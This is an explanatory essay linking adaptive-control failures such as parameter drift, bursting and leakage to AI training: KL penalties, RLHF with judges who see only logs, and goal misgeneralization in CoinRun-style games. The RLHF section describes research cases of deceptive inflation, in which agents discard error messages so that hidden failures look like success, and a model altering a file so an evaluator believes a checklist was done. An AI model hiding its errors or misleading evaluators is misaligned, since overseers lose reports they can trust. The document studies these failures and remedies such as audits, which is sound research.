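Here θu = (1+t)^(−1/4), so the measured error y − θu is (1/4)(1+t)^(−1/4). Multiplying it by u gives (1/4)(1+t)^(−3/4), which is the derivative of θ = (1+t)^(1/4), as the rule requires. The parameter grows without limit while the measured error goes to zero.

| Time | Input | Disturbance | Measured error | Parameter (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
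| 15 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 9,999 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 99,999,999 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 100 |

The parameter is exactly right at time 15 and off by 8 at time 9,999, yet the measured error is only a fifth as large at the later time. The value of θ that would make the error zero at a given moment is y/u = (5/4)(1+t)^(1/4). Gradient descent follows this rising value and so fits the disturbance.

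The input is not persistently exciting, because the integral of u² over a window of length T is ln(1 + T/(1+t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows. Without the disturbance, this input would still have driven the parameter error to zero. The error would have been −1/(1+t), which has magnitude 1/10,000 at time 9,999.

If the input returned to 1 at time 9,999, the size of the measured error would jump from 0.025 to 7.9. The gradient rule would then correct the parameter within a few units of time. The parameter error had remained correctable, but the input had become too weak to reveal it.

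The disturbance in this example is contrived. It fades more slowly than the input and, after the first few units of time, always pushes in the same direction. If it were replaced with white noise of unit intensity, θ would be scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.7 and would show no trend. So it matters whether real disturbances push consistently in one direction.

### What Rohrs and colleagues found

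By the end of the 1970s theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure, such as an upper limit on the number of its modes. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that every physical system has fast dynamics that its model omits and is subject to disturbances such as the 60-hertz hum of mains electricity. Their work, first presented in 1982, started a long dispute.

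The system in the main simulations responds to its input with a simple lag and settles at twice the input. It also has two faster, well-damped modes that the controller's design ignores. The controller applies the input u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the set point (the desired output) and y is the output, and it adjusts k_r and k_y by a gradient rule. In one run, the set point was 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t was added to the output. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but k_y drifted for hundreds of seconds until the system became unstable. With a set point of 0 and a constant disturbance of 3, the same thing happened more slowly.

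The parameters drift because the rule multiplies the measured error by the signals that the controller uses and adds up the result over time. A disturbance in the output enters both factors. The product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, so the sum grows in proportion to time. Ordinary hum is therefore enough to supply a steady push, which is the kind that moves a neutral mode furthest.

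The output did not reveal the drift because very different parameter values can hold it at the same set point. Holding the output at a constant set point requires 2(k_r + k_y) = 1. The starting values in the simulations, 1.14 and −0.65, nearly satisfy this equation, and 10.5 and −10 satisfy it exactly. In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström explained that a constant set point leaves a line of equilibria, and that disturbances make the parameters drift along it. A set point that varies as a sine wave reduces the line to a single point.

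In the designer's simplified model, the system is stable for every negative k_y. When the two omitted modes are included, a standard stability calculation gives a stability limit of about −17. The drift therefore seems harmless in the only model the designer has, but the real system becomes unstable once k_y passes that limit.

Weakening the disturbance delays instability but does not prevent it. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. With a constant set point, every controller drifted at every frequency of sinusoidal disturbance they tried. They concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only with a safeguard, such as the ability to switch to a backup controller known to be stable. These results apply to the algorithms as published.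 Åström noted that several adaptive systems in practical use already monitored their excitation and, when it was too low, added test signals or switched adaptation off.

### Bursting

Drift can also end in a temporary failure that repairs itself and then recurs. Engineers call this bursting, and Brian Anderson analysed it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). Annaswamy and Fradkov retell one of Anderson's examples, a system with a single state and a constant target of 1. With the simplest numbers, it is

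y(k+1) = y(k) + u(k)

u(k) = −θ₁y(k) + θ₂

Whenever θ₁ = θ₂, as in the pairs (1, 1) and (5, 5), an output that has reached 1 stays there, because the input is then zero. The pairs differ only in their effect on a deviation from the target, which is multiplied by 1 − θ₁ at each step. When both parameters are 1, a deviation disappears in one step. At 1.9 and 2.1 it alternates in sign, shrinking by a tenth per step at 1.9 and growing by a tenth at 2.1. If the parameters stayed at 2.1, a deviation of 0.001 would grow to 1 in about 73 steps.

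While the output stays at 1, the signal is φ = (−1, 1), which leaves the direction (1, 1) unexcited. Small disturbances keep the output slightly off target, so the updates have a small component in this direction, and the pair can drift from 1 towards 2 with almost no change in the output. After the pair passes 2, the output starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes φ vary, which excites the direction (1, 1) and exposes the parameter error. The gradient rule then corrects the parameters enough to restore stability, the output settles at 1 again, and the drift can resume from a new pair.

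Some theorists had conjectured that this kind of self-correction always keeps the parameters bounded. *Parameter drift instability in disturbance-free adaptive systems* (Lawrence, Sethares and Ren, 1993) gives counterexamples in which, even without any disturbance, a parameter drifts without limit and the correction never starts.

A burst repairs the parameters only because adaptation is still running. Many AI models have fixed weights after deployment. If a situation exposes a hidden error in such a model, the model fails, and its weights stay the same until someone notices the failure and retrains it.

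### Richer inputs and their cost

The most direct fix is to keep the signals varied. In the one-parameter example, holding the input at 1 would make the parameter error follow the fading disturbance, and the error at time 9,999 would be 0.1 instead of 8. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a general result that the parameters stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a certain constant times the largest disturbance, and that some systems become unstable with too little excitation. A counterpart in machine learning is training game-playing agents on varied game levels.

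However, a test signal disturbs the system that the controller is supposed to hold steady. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name dual control, and in reinforcement learning it is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Brivadis, Chaillet and Auriol encountered it in a mathematical model of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease (*Adaptive observer and control of spatiotemporal delayed neural fields*, 2024). Their controller estimates the strength of connections between neurons and uses the estimates to suppress abnormal oscillations. One version brings the activity exactly to its target. They had to modify it to guarantee that the estimates also converge to the true strengths, and the modified version only brings the activity close to the target.

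Excitation can even cause drift. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, studied systems in which a parameter error affects the measured error only after a lag. If a signal oscillates so fast that the lag exceeds a quarter of its cycle, the average correction moves the parameter away from its true value. They proved that slow adaptation is stable if the helpful frequencies outweigh the harmful ones in a certain weighted sum, and showed that it can be unstable if the harmful ones dominate. This instability can occur even with persistent excitation and a lower learning rate. Filtering out the harmful frequencies can prevent it, if the designer knows which they are.

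Several controllers can also identify parameters together. Cao and colleagues studied networks of estimators that each receive a signal exciting only some directions. By exchanging estimates with their neighbours, all of them can recover every parameter, provided that each direction is excited for at least one estimator. No single input has to be rich, but someone has to arrange for the inputs to complement one another.

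### Leakage, limits and pauses

Other remedies change the update rule. Leakage adds a pull towards a reference value θ₀:

dθ/dt = γφe − σ(θ − θ₀)

The number σ sets the strength of the pull, which acts even when there is no measured error. A hidden neutral mode then decays at rate σ, and a bounded push can move it only a bounded distance. In *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984), Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic analysed drift as one of five ways adaptive controllers become unstable. They gave conditions under which a modified controller avoids all five if it starts close enough to its target.

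The cost of leakage is bias. With one parameter, a constant input u, a learning rate of 1 and no disturbance, the estimate settles at

θ = (u²θ* + σθ₀)/(u² + σ)

If the true value is 2, the reference value is 0 and σ = 0.01, the estimate is 1.98 with an input of 1, 1 with an input of 0.1, and 0.02 with an input of 0.01. Leakage thus pulls an estimate toward the reference value when the data don't strongly support it, even if the estimate was correct.

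In the example where θ diverged, this amount of leakage makes θ rise to about 2.2 and then fall towards zero. At time 9,999, θ is 0.125, so the parameter error is about 1.9 instead of 8. The measured error is 0.124, five times as large as without leakage, so anyone who compared the two versions by measured error alone would choose the one that diverges.

Leakage can itself permit bursts. Cao and colleagues note that bursts occur with or without leakage when excitation is lacking. Suppose a system multiplies its output by 1.2 at each step, and feedback of strength θ is applied to stop the growth, so that y(k+1) = (1.2 − θ)y(k). The system is stable if θ is between 0.2 and 2.2. Once the output is close to zero, the gradient rule barely changes θ, so a leakage of 1% per step takes it from 1.2 to below 0.2 in about 180 steps. The output then grows until it is large enough for the gradient rule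 to raise θ again. The leakage causes this failure because it pulls θ towards a reference value of zero, where the system is unstable.

A designer can instead set limits that the parameters may not cross. In the diverging example, a limit of 5 would stop θ at time 624 and hold it at 5, still off by 3. Limits don't bias a parameter that stays inside them, but the designer must know where the safe region ends. For the system that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, a limit of −10 on k_y would have excluded the unstable values below −17, but a designer working from the simplified model would have had no reason to set one.

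Another option is to stop adapting whenever the measured error is small enough that disturbances could have caused it. This dead zone resembles the dead band in the reactor study, where reacting to small errors did more harm than good. The zone has to be as wide as the largest expected disturbance to be sure of ignoring it. In the diverging example, that width is 0.75 and the measured error starts at 0.25, so the parameter would never move from its wrong starting value of 1. Åström gave the more general advice not to fit a model to bad data.

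### Leakage in machine learning

Annaswamy and Fradkov note that adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to the loss has the same effect as leakage. This penalty is called L2 regularization in machine learning. With plain gradient descent, it amounts to weight decay, the form of leakage described earlier with a reference value of zero.

The pull of weight decay is usually weak. At the rate of 0.99999 per step calculated earlier, another 5,000 training steps would remove only about 5% of a hidden deviation. A larger problem is that weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, and a network with all its weights at zero does nothing useful. An engineer designing an adaptive controller can choose a reference value at which the controller is known to work.

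Language-model training has a second counterpart with a more sensible reference. When developers train a model on rewards, they often subtract a penalty for leaving a reference model, usually a copy from before that stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for its responses differ from those of the reference model. If training maximizes the reward r minus this penalty exactly, the probabilities π of any two responses a and b to the same prompt satisfy

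π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

where π_ref stands for the reference model's probabilities. If the rewards are equal, the model keeps the reference model's preference between the two responses. If they differ, the model moves towards the better one but keeps some of its old preference, just as leakage biases an estimate even when the data are correct. On the training prompts, then, the penalty behaves much like leakage.

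The comparison fails in the directions where leakage is most needed. The penalty depends only on the model's responses to training prompts. Near the reference model it is approximately (β/2)xᵀFx, where x is the change in the weights and the matrix F measures how strongly each change affects the response probabilities on those prompts. A direction v that doesn't affect them has Fv = 0, so the penalty doesn't pull the weights back along it. Leakage in a controller would reduce a parameter error even in such a direction. A disposition that appears only off-distribution can therefore change while both the reward and the penalty stay the same. Experiments are needed to determine whether such dispositions do drift in language models.

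A penalty on the distance between the weights and their reference values would be closer to leakage in adaptive control, since it acts in every direction in weight space. It would also resist useful changes to the weights and preserve any value error the reference model already had.

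## Learning values from human judges who see only part of what happened

Many rewards in language-model training come from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses or recorded actions and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the AI model to score highly on it. The reward model is an estimate of what the judges value, so this method can correct a value error only if the error affects their choices. Judges often see only a finished answer or the log of a long task, so two very different courses of action can look the same to them.

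### What comparisons determine when judges see everything

Let G(s) be the return of a history s, meaning the total value to the judges of everything that happened in it. The usual model assumes that a judge prefers s to s′ with probability

P = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how consistent the judge is. Such a judge usually picks the better history but makes more mistakes when the returns are close. With β = 1, the better history wins 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1 and 88% if they differ by 2. Because σ is one-to-one, the calculation also works backwards:

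G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P))

With unlimited data, the choice frequencies therefore determine every difference between returns, which fixes G up to an additive constant. The constant does not affect which policy (rule for how the AI acts) is best.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) asked what such data determine about the reward function, which values single steps instead of whole histories. The data do not determine it uniquely. For any function Φ of the state, one can add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The intermediate terms cancel in the total, so if Φ has the same value at every starting state, all returns change by the same constant and the judges' choices do not change. This ambiguity is harmless because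 the best policy also stays the same. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity a problem only when reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use.

Comparisons of complete histories also don't constrain the reward for steps that can't occur in the training environment, which matters if a developer uses the reward function in another environment. Demonstrations of good behavior, another common source of data, constrain the reward even less. If an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward function that fits the demonstrations can give that action any expected reward there, at least when rewards depend on the result of a step.

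Judges reveal more about the returns if they sometimes make mistakes. A judge who never did would reveal only the order of the returns, so returns of 0, 1 and 10 would look the same as returns of 0, 9 and 10. The difference matters because an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes, worth 5 on average, is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. The frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart the returns are, but only if mistakes follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real human data are unlikely to match such assumptions exactly.

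### The belief matrix and the ambiguity theorem

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, kept this model of choice but restricted what the judges see. The AI has access to the full state. The judges see an observation o, such as a log, and form a belief about which history produced it. These beliefs make up a matrix B with a row for each observation and a column for each history, so that each row contains probabilities that add up to 1. The expected returns are then BG, and a judge prefers o to o′ with probability

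P = σ(β((BG)(o) − (BG)(o′)))

This B is closer in role to the output matrix C of a linear system, since it determines what reaches the people doing the correcting. It is different from the system's input matrix, which is also written B.

The choice frequencies now fix BG up to a constant, and different returns G can give the same BG. One restriction narrows them down. A return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so G must lie in im Γ, the set of return functions that some reward function produces. Let ker B be the set of return functions G′ with BG′ = 0. The theorem of Lang and colleagues is that a return function G̃ leads to exactly the same choice probabilities as G if and only if

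G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

for some constant c. They call ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity. The proof is short. Equal choice probabilities mean that BG̃ and BG differ by a constant c. Each row of B adds up to 1, so B leaves constants unchanged, and B(G̃ − G − c) = 0.

Adding G′ to the true returns doesn't change any comparison, just as adding an unobservable state to a linear system's true state doesn't change any reading. The theorem already assumes unlimited perfect data, so more judges can't help.

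If each history produces one fixed observation and two histories produce the same one, B has more columns than rows, so ker B contains nonzero vectors. Only the restriction to im Γ can then remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues give an example in which it does. Two states look identical to the judges but tend to last for different lengths of time before something recognizable happens, so comparing histories with different delays separates the two states' rewards. In a linear system, A can remove ambiguity in a similar way, by letting a variable that the sensor misses affect later readings.

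### Three outcomes, two of which look alike

Suppose an AI agent can leave a task undone, complete it cleanly, or make an error and hide it. Judges can tell when the task is undone, but they cannot distinguish a clean success from a hidden error and consider the two equally likely. The rows of B are then (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, ½).

| | Undone | Clean success | Hidden error | Expected returns that judges compare |
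|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns G₁ | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 and 0 |
| Returns G₂ | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 and 0 |

Judges choose each observation half the time under either set of returns, but the best policy under G₁ is to succeed cleanly, and the best policy under G₂ is to make an error and hide it. The two return functions differ by (0, −10, 10), which lies in ker B, the set of all multiples of (0, 1, −1). Each outcome is a single state with its own reward, so every return function lies in im Γ, and restricting to im Γ rules none of them out. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that for any true returns, and any nonzero probabilities the judges give to the two outcomes that look alike, some return function fits all the comparisons and ranks the hidden error highest.

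Nobody has the values in G₂, and an assumption such as "a hidden error is never worth more than a clean success" would exclude them. But that assumption comes from the developer, not from the comparisons. It is easy to supply here because the example has only one kind of hidden event and everyone can name it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The theorem describes a learner that knows B. Standard RLHF instead assumes that judges see everything, so it assigns each history the return that judges expect based on what they observed. It then selects the policy with the highest average judged return, J_obs, instead of the highest average true return, J. Lang and colleagues argue that direct preference optimization, a variant that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

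Let E⁺ be the average amount by which judges overestimate a policy's returns and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them, so that J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means a higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification means a lower E⁻ together with a lower J. The policy corrects the judges' doubts but gives up true return to do so, like a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done.

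A policy that looks better to the judges than the truly best policy (higher J_obs) but is worse (lower J) must show at least one of these failures relative to the best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ is larger, so its E⁺ must be higher or its E⁻ lower. Neither definition involves intentions.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then has three options. It can stop, install CUDA (Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips) with normal logging, or install CUDA with a command that discards error messages. If stopping scores 0, a success scores 10, a logged failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, which includes a penalty of 1 for hiding it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped or it hid a failure. If judges give probability h to a hidden failure, they value such a log at −6h, so hiding a failure looks better to them than logging it whenever h is below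 5/6.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and h is 0.5. The judges value discarding errors at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5, although its true value is 2. They correctly value normal logging at 2.5. Standard RLHF therefore selects the policy that discards errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

More suspicious judges prevent this but can cause the opposite failure, overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop. But judges with h = 0.9 value the log from stopping at −5.4, because they suspect a hidden failure. An installation with normal logging has a true value of −3.5 and looks better to them, so standard RLHF selects an installation that will probably fail.

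In the second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then stop or try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The NumPy installer logs only errors by default, so a successful installation leaves the same log as stopping. The agent can also choose an installation with a long log. A quiet success is worth 5 more than stopping, a success with a long log 4 more, and a failure 1 less. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, the quiet version is the best choice, worth 2 more than stopping on average. Standard RLHF never selects it, because stopping produces the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure. If judges are 90% confident that a silent log means success, they value stopping at 4.5. If they are only 10% confident, standard RLHF selects the installation with the long log.

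Judges can't always fix this by choosing differently. In another of the paper's examples, no pattern of choices leads standard RLHF to the best action. That action looks the same to the judges as a worse one, but it sometimes ends in the result of a third action, which they can recognize. If the judges' choices make the two look-alikes score higher than the third action, RLHF selects the worse look-alike because it never ends in the third action's result. If their choices make the look-alikes score lower, RLHF selects the third action.

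Lang and colleagues trained policies with simulated judges while varying the penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example, the results matched the theory in all but four settings. Since the simulated judges follow the model exactly, these results test the derivation, not how people behave.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects some evidence from larger systems. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand because they thought it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. In work from 2024, a language model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist, and other language models led people who had little time or expertise to misjudge the quality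 of answers and programs.

### A hidden part that does not move but can be exploited

In this model, the judges' true returns are constant, and so is the set of alternatives that fit their choices. The ambiguity therefore has no rate of growth or decay, unlike a hidden mode. It most closely resembles a neutral mode with no disturbances acting on it.

Training changes the learner's estimate, but not in the ambiguous directions. If the learner knows B and adjusts its estimated returns by gradient descent, the updates have no component in ker B, just as an adaptive controller's updates have none in unexcited directions. In the three-outcome example, learners that start from returns of (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1) both keep their initial estimates, so the first favors clean success and the second favors hidden errors.

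Harm can therefore occur without any drift. Feedback in a linear system doesn't depend on an unobservable mode and moves it only as a side effect. Policy training, however, searches for anything that raises the judged return, with no penalty for lowering the true return where judges can't see. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result of Lang and colleagues in terms of the evaluation error J_obs − J. An inferior policy can look optimal only if its evaluation error exceeds that of the best policy by at least the true return it loses. In the CUDA example with even odds, discarding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 and raises the evaluation error by 1.5.

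This selection can also make judges' accurate beliefs false. Before training, half of the logs that don't mention CUDA might conceal a failure. Once training has selected the policy that discards errors, all of them do. Lang and colleagues prove that if judges knew the current policy exactly, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J for every policy. The training failures therefore occur only when judges' beliefs don't keep up with the policy. Judges might become more suspicious once they discover hidden failures. But if their suspicion makes training favor normal logging, logs that don't mention CUDA become rare, and the judges have little evidence to keep their suspicion accurate.

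### Modelling what the judges believe

Developers who knew B could include it in reward learning and look for returns G such that BG fits the comparisons. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings of the installation examples. In each setting, they trained a reward model on all 28 pairs of histories and computed the best policy for it. They repeated this ten times per setting, always with the same result. The returns in the table follow from the paper's reward values and are relative to stopping after the first package.

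| Setting | Standard RLHF selects | Its true return | Its judged return | Belief-aware learning selects | Best true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, judges 50% suspicious | Install, discard errors | 2.0 | 3.5 | Install, discard errors | 2.5 |
| CUDA, 10% success, judges 90% suspicious | Install, log normally | −3.5 | −3.5 | Stop | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% success, judges 90% trusting | Stop | 0 | 4.5 | Install quietly | 2.0 |
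| NumPy, 50% success, judges 10% trusting | Install, long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | Install quietly | 2.0 |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, while belief-aware learning found it in three. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons left the return function ambiguous. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the command discards errors, so comparisons determine only an average of the two returns. A return function that greatly favors success with discarded errors therefore fits the data, and the policy that maximizes it hides failures. The same ambiguity exists in the other CUDA setting, where the authors attribute the correct result to luck.

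The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a quiet success looks the same to the judges as stopping early. The states in the early-stop history also occur in histories that the judges can recognize, and comparisons involving those histories determine the value of stopping. The average for the silent log then gives the value of a quiet success.

When the judges' comparisons fit more than one set of values, modelling the judges' beliefs can do worse than ignoring them. Suppose two options look the same to the judges and are each worth 0, while a third is recognizable and worth 1. Standard RLHF learns returns of (0, 0, 1) and correctly picks the third. But if the judges consider the two look-alikes equally likely, returns of (2, −2, 1) also fit their comparisons, because 2 and −2 average to 0. A learner that models the judges' beliefs could settle on these returns and pick the first option.

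Nobody knows B exactly, so the effect of errors in it matters. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the errors in the returns also depends on how much information B preserves. In one of their examples, two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and judges identify each correctly two-thirds of the time. The expected returns are then 0 and 1. A learner that knows the judges' reliability multiplies this difference by 3 and recovers the true difference of 3. If it assumes a reliability q instead, it infers a difference of 1/(2q − 1), which is 1.25 for q = 0.9 and 5 for q = 0.6. For q = 0.4 the difference is −5, so the learner ranks the outcomes backwards.

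When an observation is ambiguous, a wrong model of the judges' beliefs can rule out the true returns. Suppose the true returns in the three-outcome example are (0, 5, −5) and the judges are 80% confident that the work is clean. They value the ambiguous observation at 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. A learner that assumes they are 50% confident looks for two returns that average 3, which excludes the true pair because 5 and −5 average 0.

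*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the judges' model cannot be learned from the same comparisons for a related model, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the reward difference times the judge's attention, plus a default tendency towards one option. With suitable defaults, any rewards and levels of attention can reproduce all the choice frequencies. For example, a judge who pays full attention and chooses the first option 73% of the time might value it 1 more than the second and have no default, or value it 1 less and have a default of 2 in its favor. Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger reward model would distinguish these explanations.

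Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form probabilities over complete histories. Lang and Forré therefore describe a belief as a list of features and their strengths, such as how firmly the robot hand grasped the ball, and assume that judges value each feature separately. In their model, E contains the features that judges believe in for each observation, Λ contains the actual features of each history, and V is the set of reward values that the developer considers possible. The ambiguity is Λ(ker E ∩ V). Knowing more about the judges' values reduces it by making V smaller.

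The ambiguity vanishes if the actual feature list of every history is a weighted sum of the feature lists that judges believe to be true when they see particular observations. Judges can therefore be wrong about a particular video, as long as the developer knows what they believed. If they praise the robot hand because they think it is holding the ball, the learner should attribute the praise to holding the ball, not to the hand's position in front of it.

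Developers can't realistically know the judges' features exactly either, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement. The developer's model need only be able to represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true belief model allows. If this broader model has no ambiguity, it yields the correct returns. They propose building such a model by adapting foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, but do not test this.

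### Showing the judges more

The alternative is to change what the judges see, which adds rows to B much as a new sensor adds rows to C. In the three-outcome example, suppose audits reveal some of the hidden errors and judges compare the revealed errors with undone work. This adds the row (0, 0, 1), which makes B invertible. Judges with returns G₁ prefer undone work to a revealed error, while judges with returns G₂ prefer the error. The audits needn't cover every case, but the learner must know which comparisons involved an audit. The reward model must also receive the full record, including what the judges of unaudited cases didn't see.

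Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. *RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which judges give feedback after seeing simulated consequences of an AI's behavior. This helps if the simulation reproduces the consequences that would have changed the judges' minds. Judges could also question the AI about what happened, but they would need a way to get truthful answers and to translate the AI's internal concepts into their own. Lang and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

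## Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

Even when every reward is correct, the rewards may not determine which goal an agent learns. With the human judges described above, this ambiguity came from events they could not see, but it can also come from events that never occur in training. If the intended goal and some other goal call for the same actions in every training situation, the agent may learn either one.

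An agent that learned the wrong goal in training may act as competently as before in new situations but pursue that goal instead of the intended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the term by behavior. They count an agent as pursuing a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. They exclude agents that get stuck or act at random in new situations, since those have lost the capability as well.

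### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

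An agent that ignores the coin will often hit it by accident, so the failure rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while a policy that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead used an invisible coin as the baseline, and found that their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than the invisible one.

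Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and went on to the end, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

In training the coin always lay next to a wall, so the agents could have learned to go right or to go to the wall instead of to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal was closer to "go right" than to "go to the wall". The training algorithm also includes a critic, which estimates future reward and helps compute the updates. The critic had learned a different wrong goal in the same training run. It gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on those values.

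An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly during training. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

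### How the corrective signal depends on the share of distinguishing levels

If the coin is at the end of every level, an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the end take the same actions and earn the same reward. The loss and its gradient are then the same for both, so training can't favor one over the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal is not best for the right one, and non-distinguishing otherwise.

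Suppose a fraction p of the training levels is distinguishing, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers average reward by Δ on those levels and therefore by pΔ over all levels. The average gradient mixes the gradients from both kinds of level, and only the distinguishing levels, which have weight p, push the agent toward the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for total reward per level between 0 and 1. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and p ≤ ε, then it can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. Such a policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, and therefore at most p overall.

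Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model that shows how long the correction takes. The agent is a mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only their probabilities. With two policies, and w as the probability of the one with the wrong goal, gradient ascent on the reward gives

dw/dt = −2pΔw²(1 − w)²

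Reducing w from 0.9 to 0.1 takes time 13.3/(pΔ), so halving p doubles the time. At p = 0, w does not change.

Suppose an agent with the right goal collects the coin in 90% of levels, wherever the coin is. An agent with the wrong goal also collects it in 90% of levels when it is at the end, but in only 50% when it is elsewhere, so Δ = 0.4. The table shows how many levels a tester would need for the second agent's shortfall to equal two standard errors.

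| Share of distinguishing levels, p | Loss in average reward | Levels needed, judging by the overall average | Levels needed, scoring distinguishing levels separately | Training time to reduce w from 0.9 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 300 | 63 | 330 |
| 2% | 0.008 | 6,000 | 310 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 2.3 million | 6,300 | 33,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.00004 | 225 million | 63,000 | 330,000 |

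For any p above zero, the wrong goal changes the average reward, so it is observable in principle. In practice, when p is small, the ordinary variation between won and lost games hides the change, just as noise can hide a state when the sensor registers only a thousandth of it. The number of levels needed to detect the wrong goal from the overall average grows as 1/p². Scoring the distinguishing levels separately reduces this growth to 1/p, but the tester must know which levels they are.

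The 2% in CoinRun was enough partly because the training was so long. A game lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 200,000 games, and the coin was placed at random in at least about 4,000 of them. Some other games need a larger share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to separate the two in about 1% of levels.

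Each training game can also provide too little evidence to distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that hit them. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept choosing shields over apples. The training data did contain evidence against this, since the agent had earned reward for eating apples but never for collecting shields. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, removed the problem.

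### A wrong goal that is fixed early and does not drift

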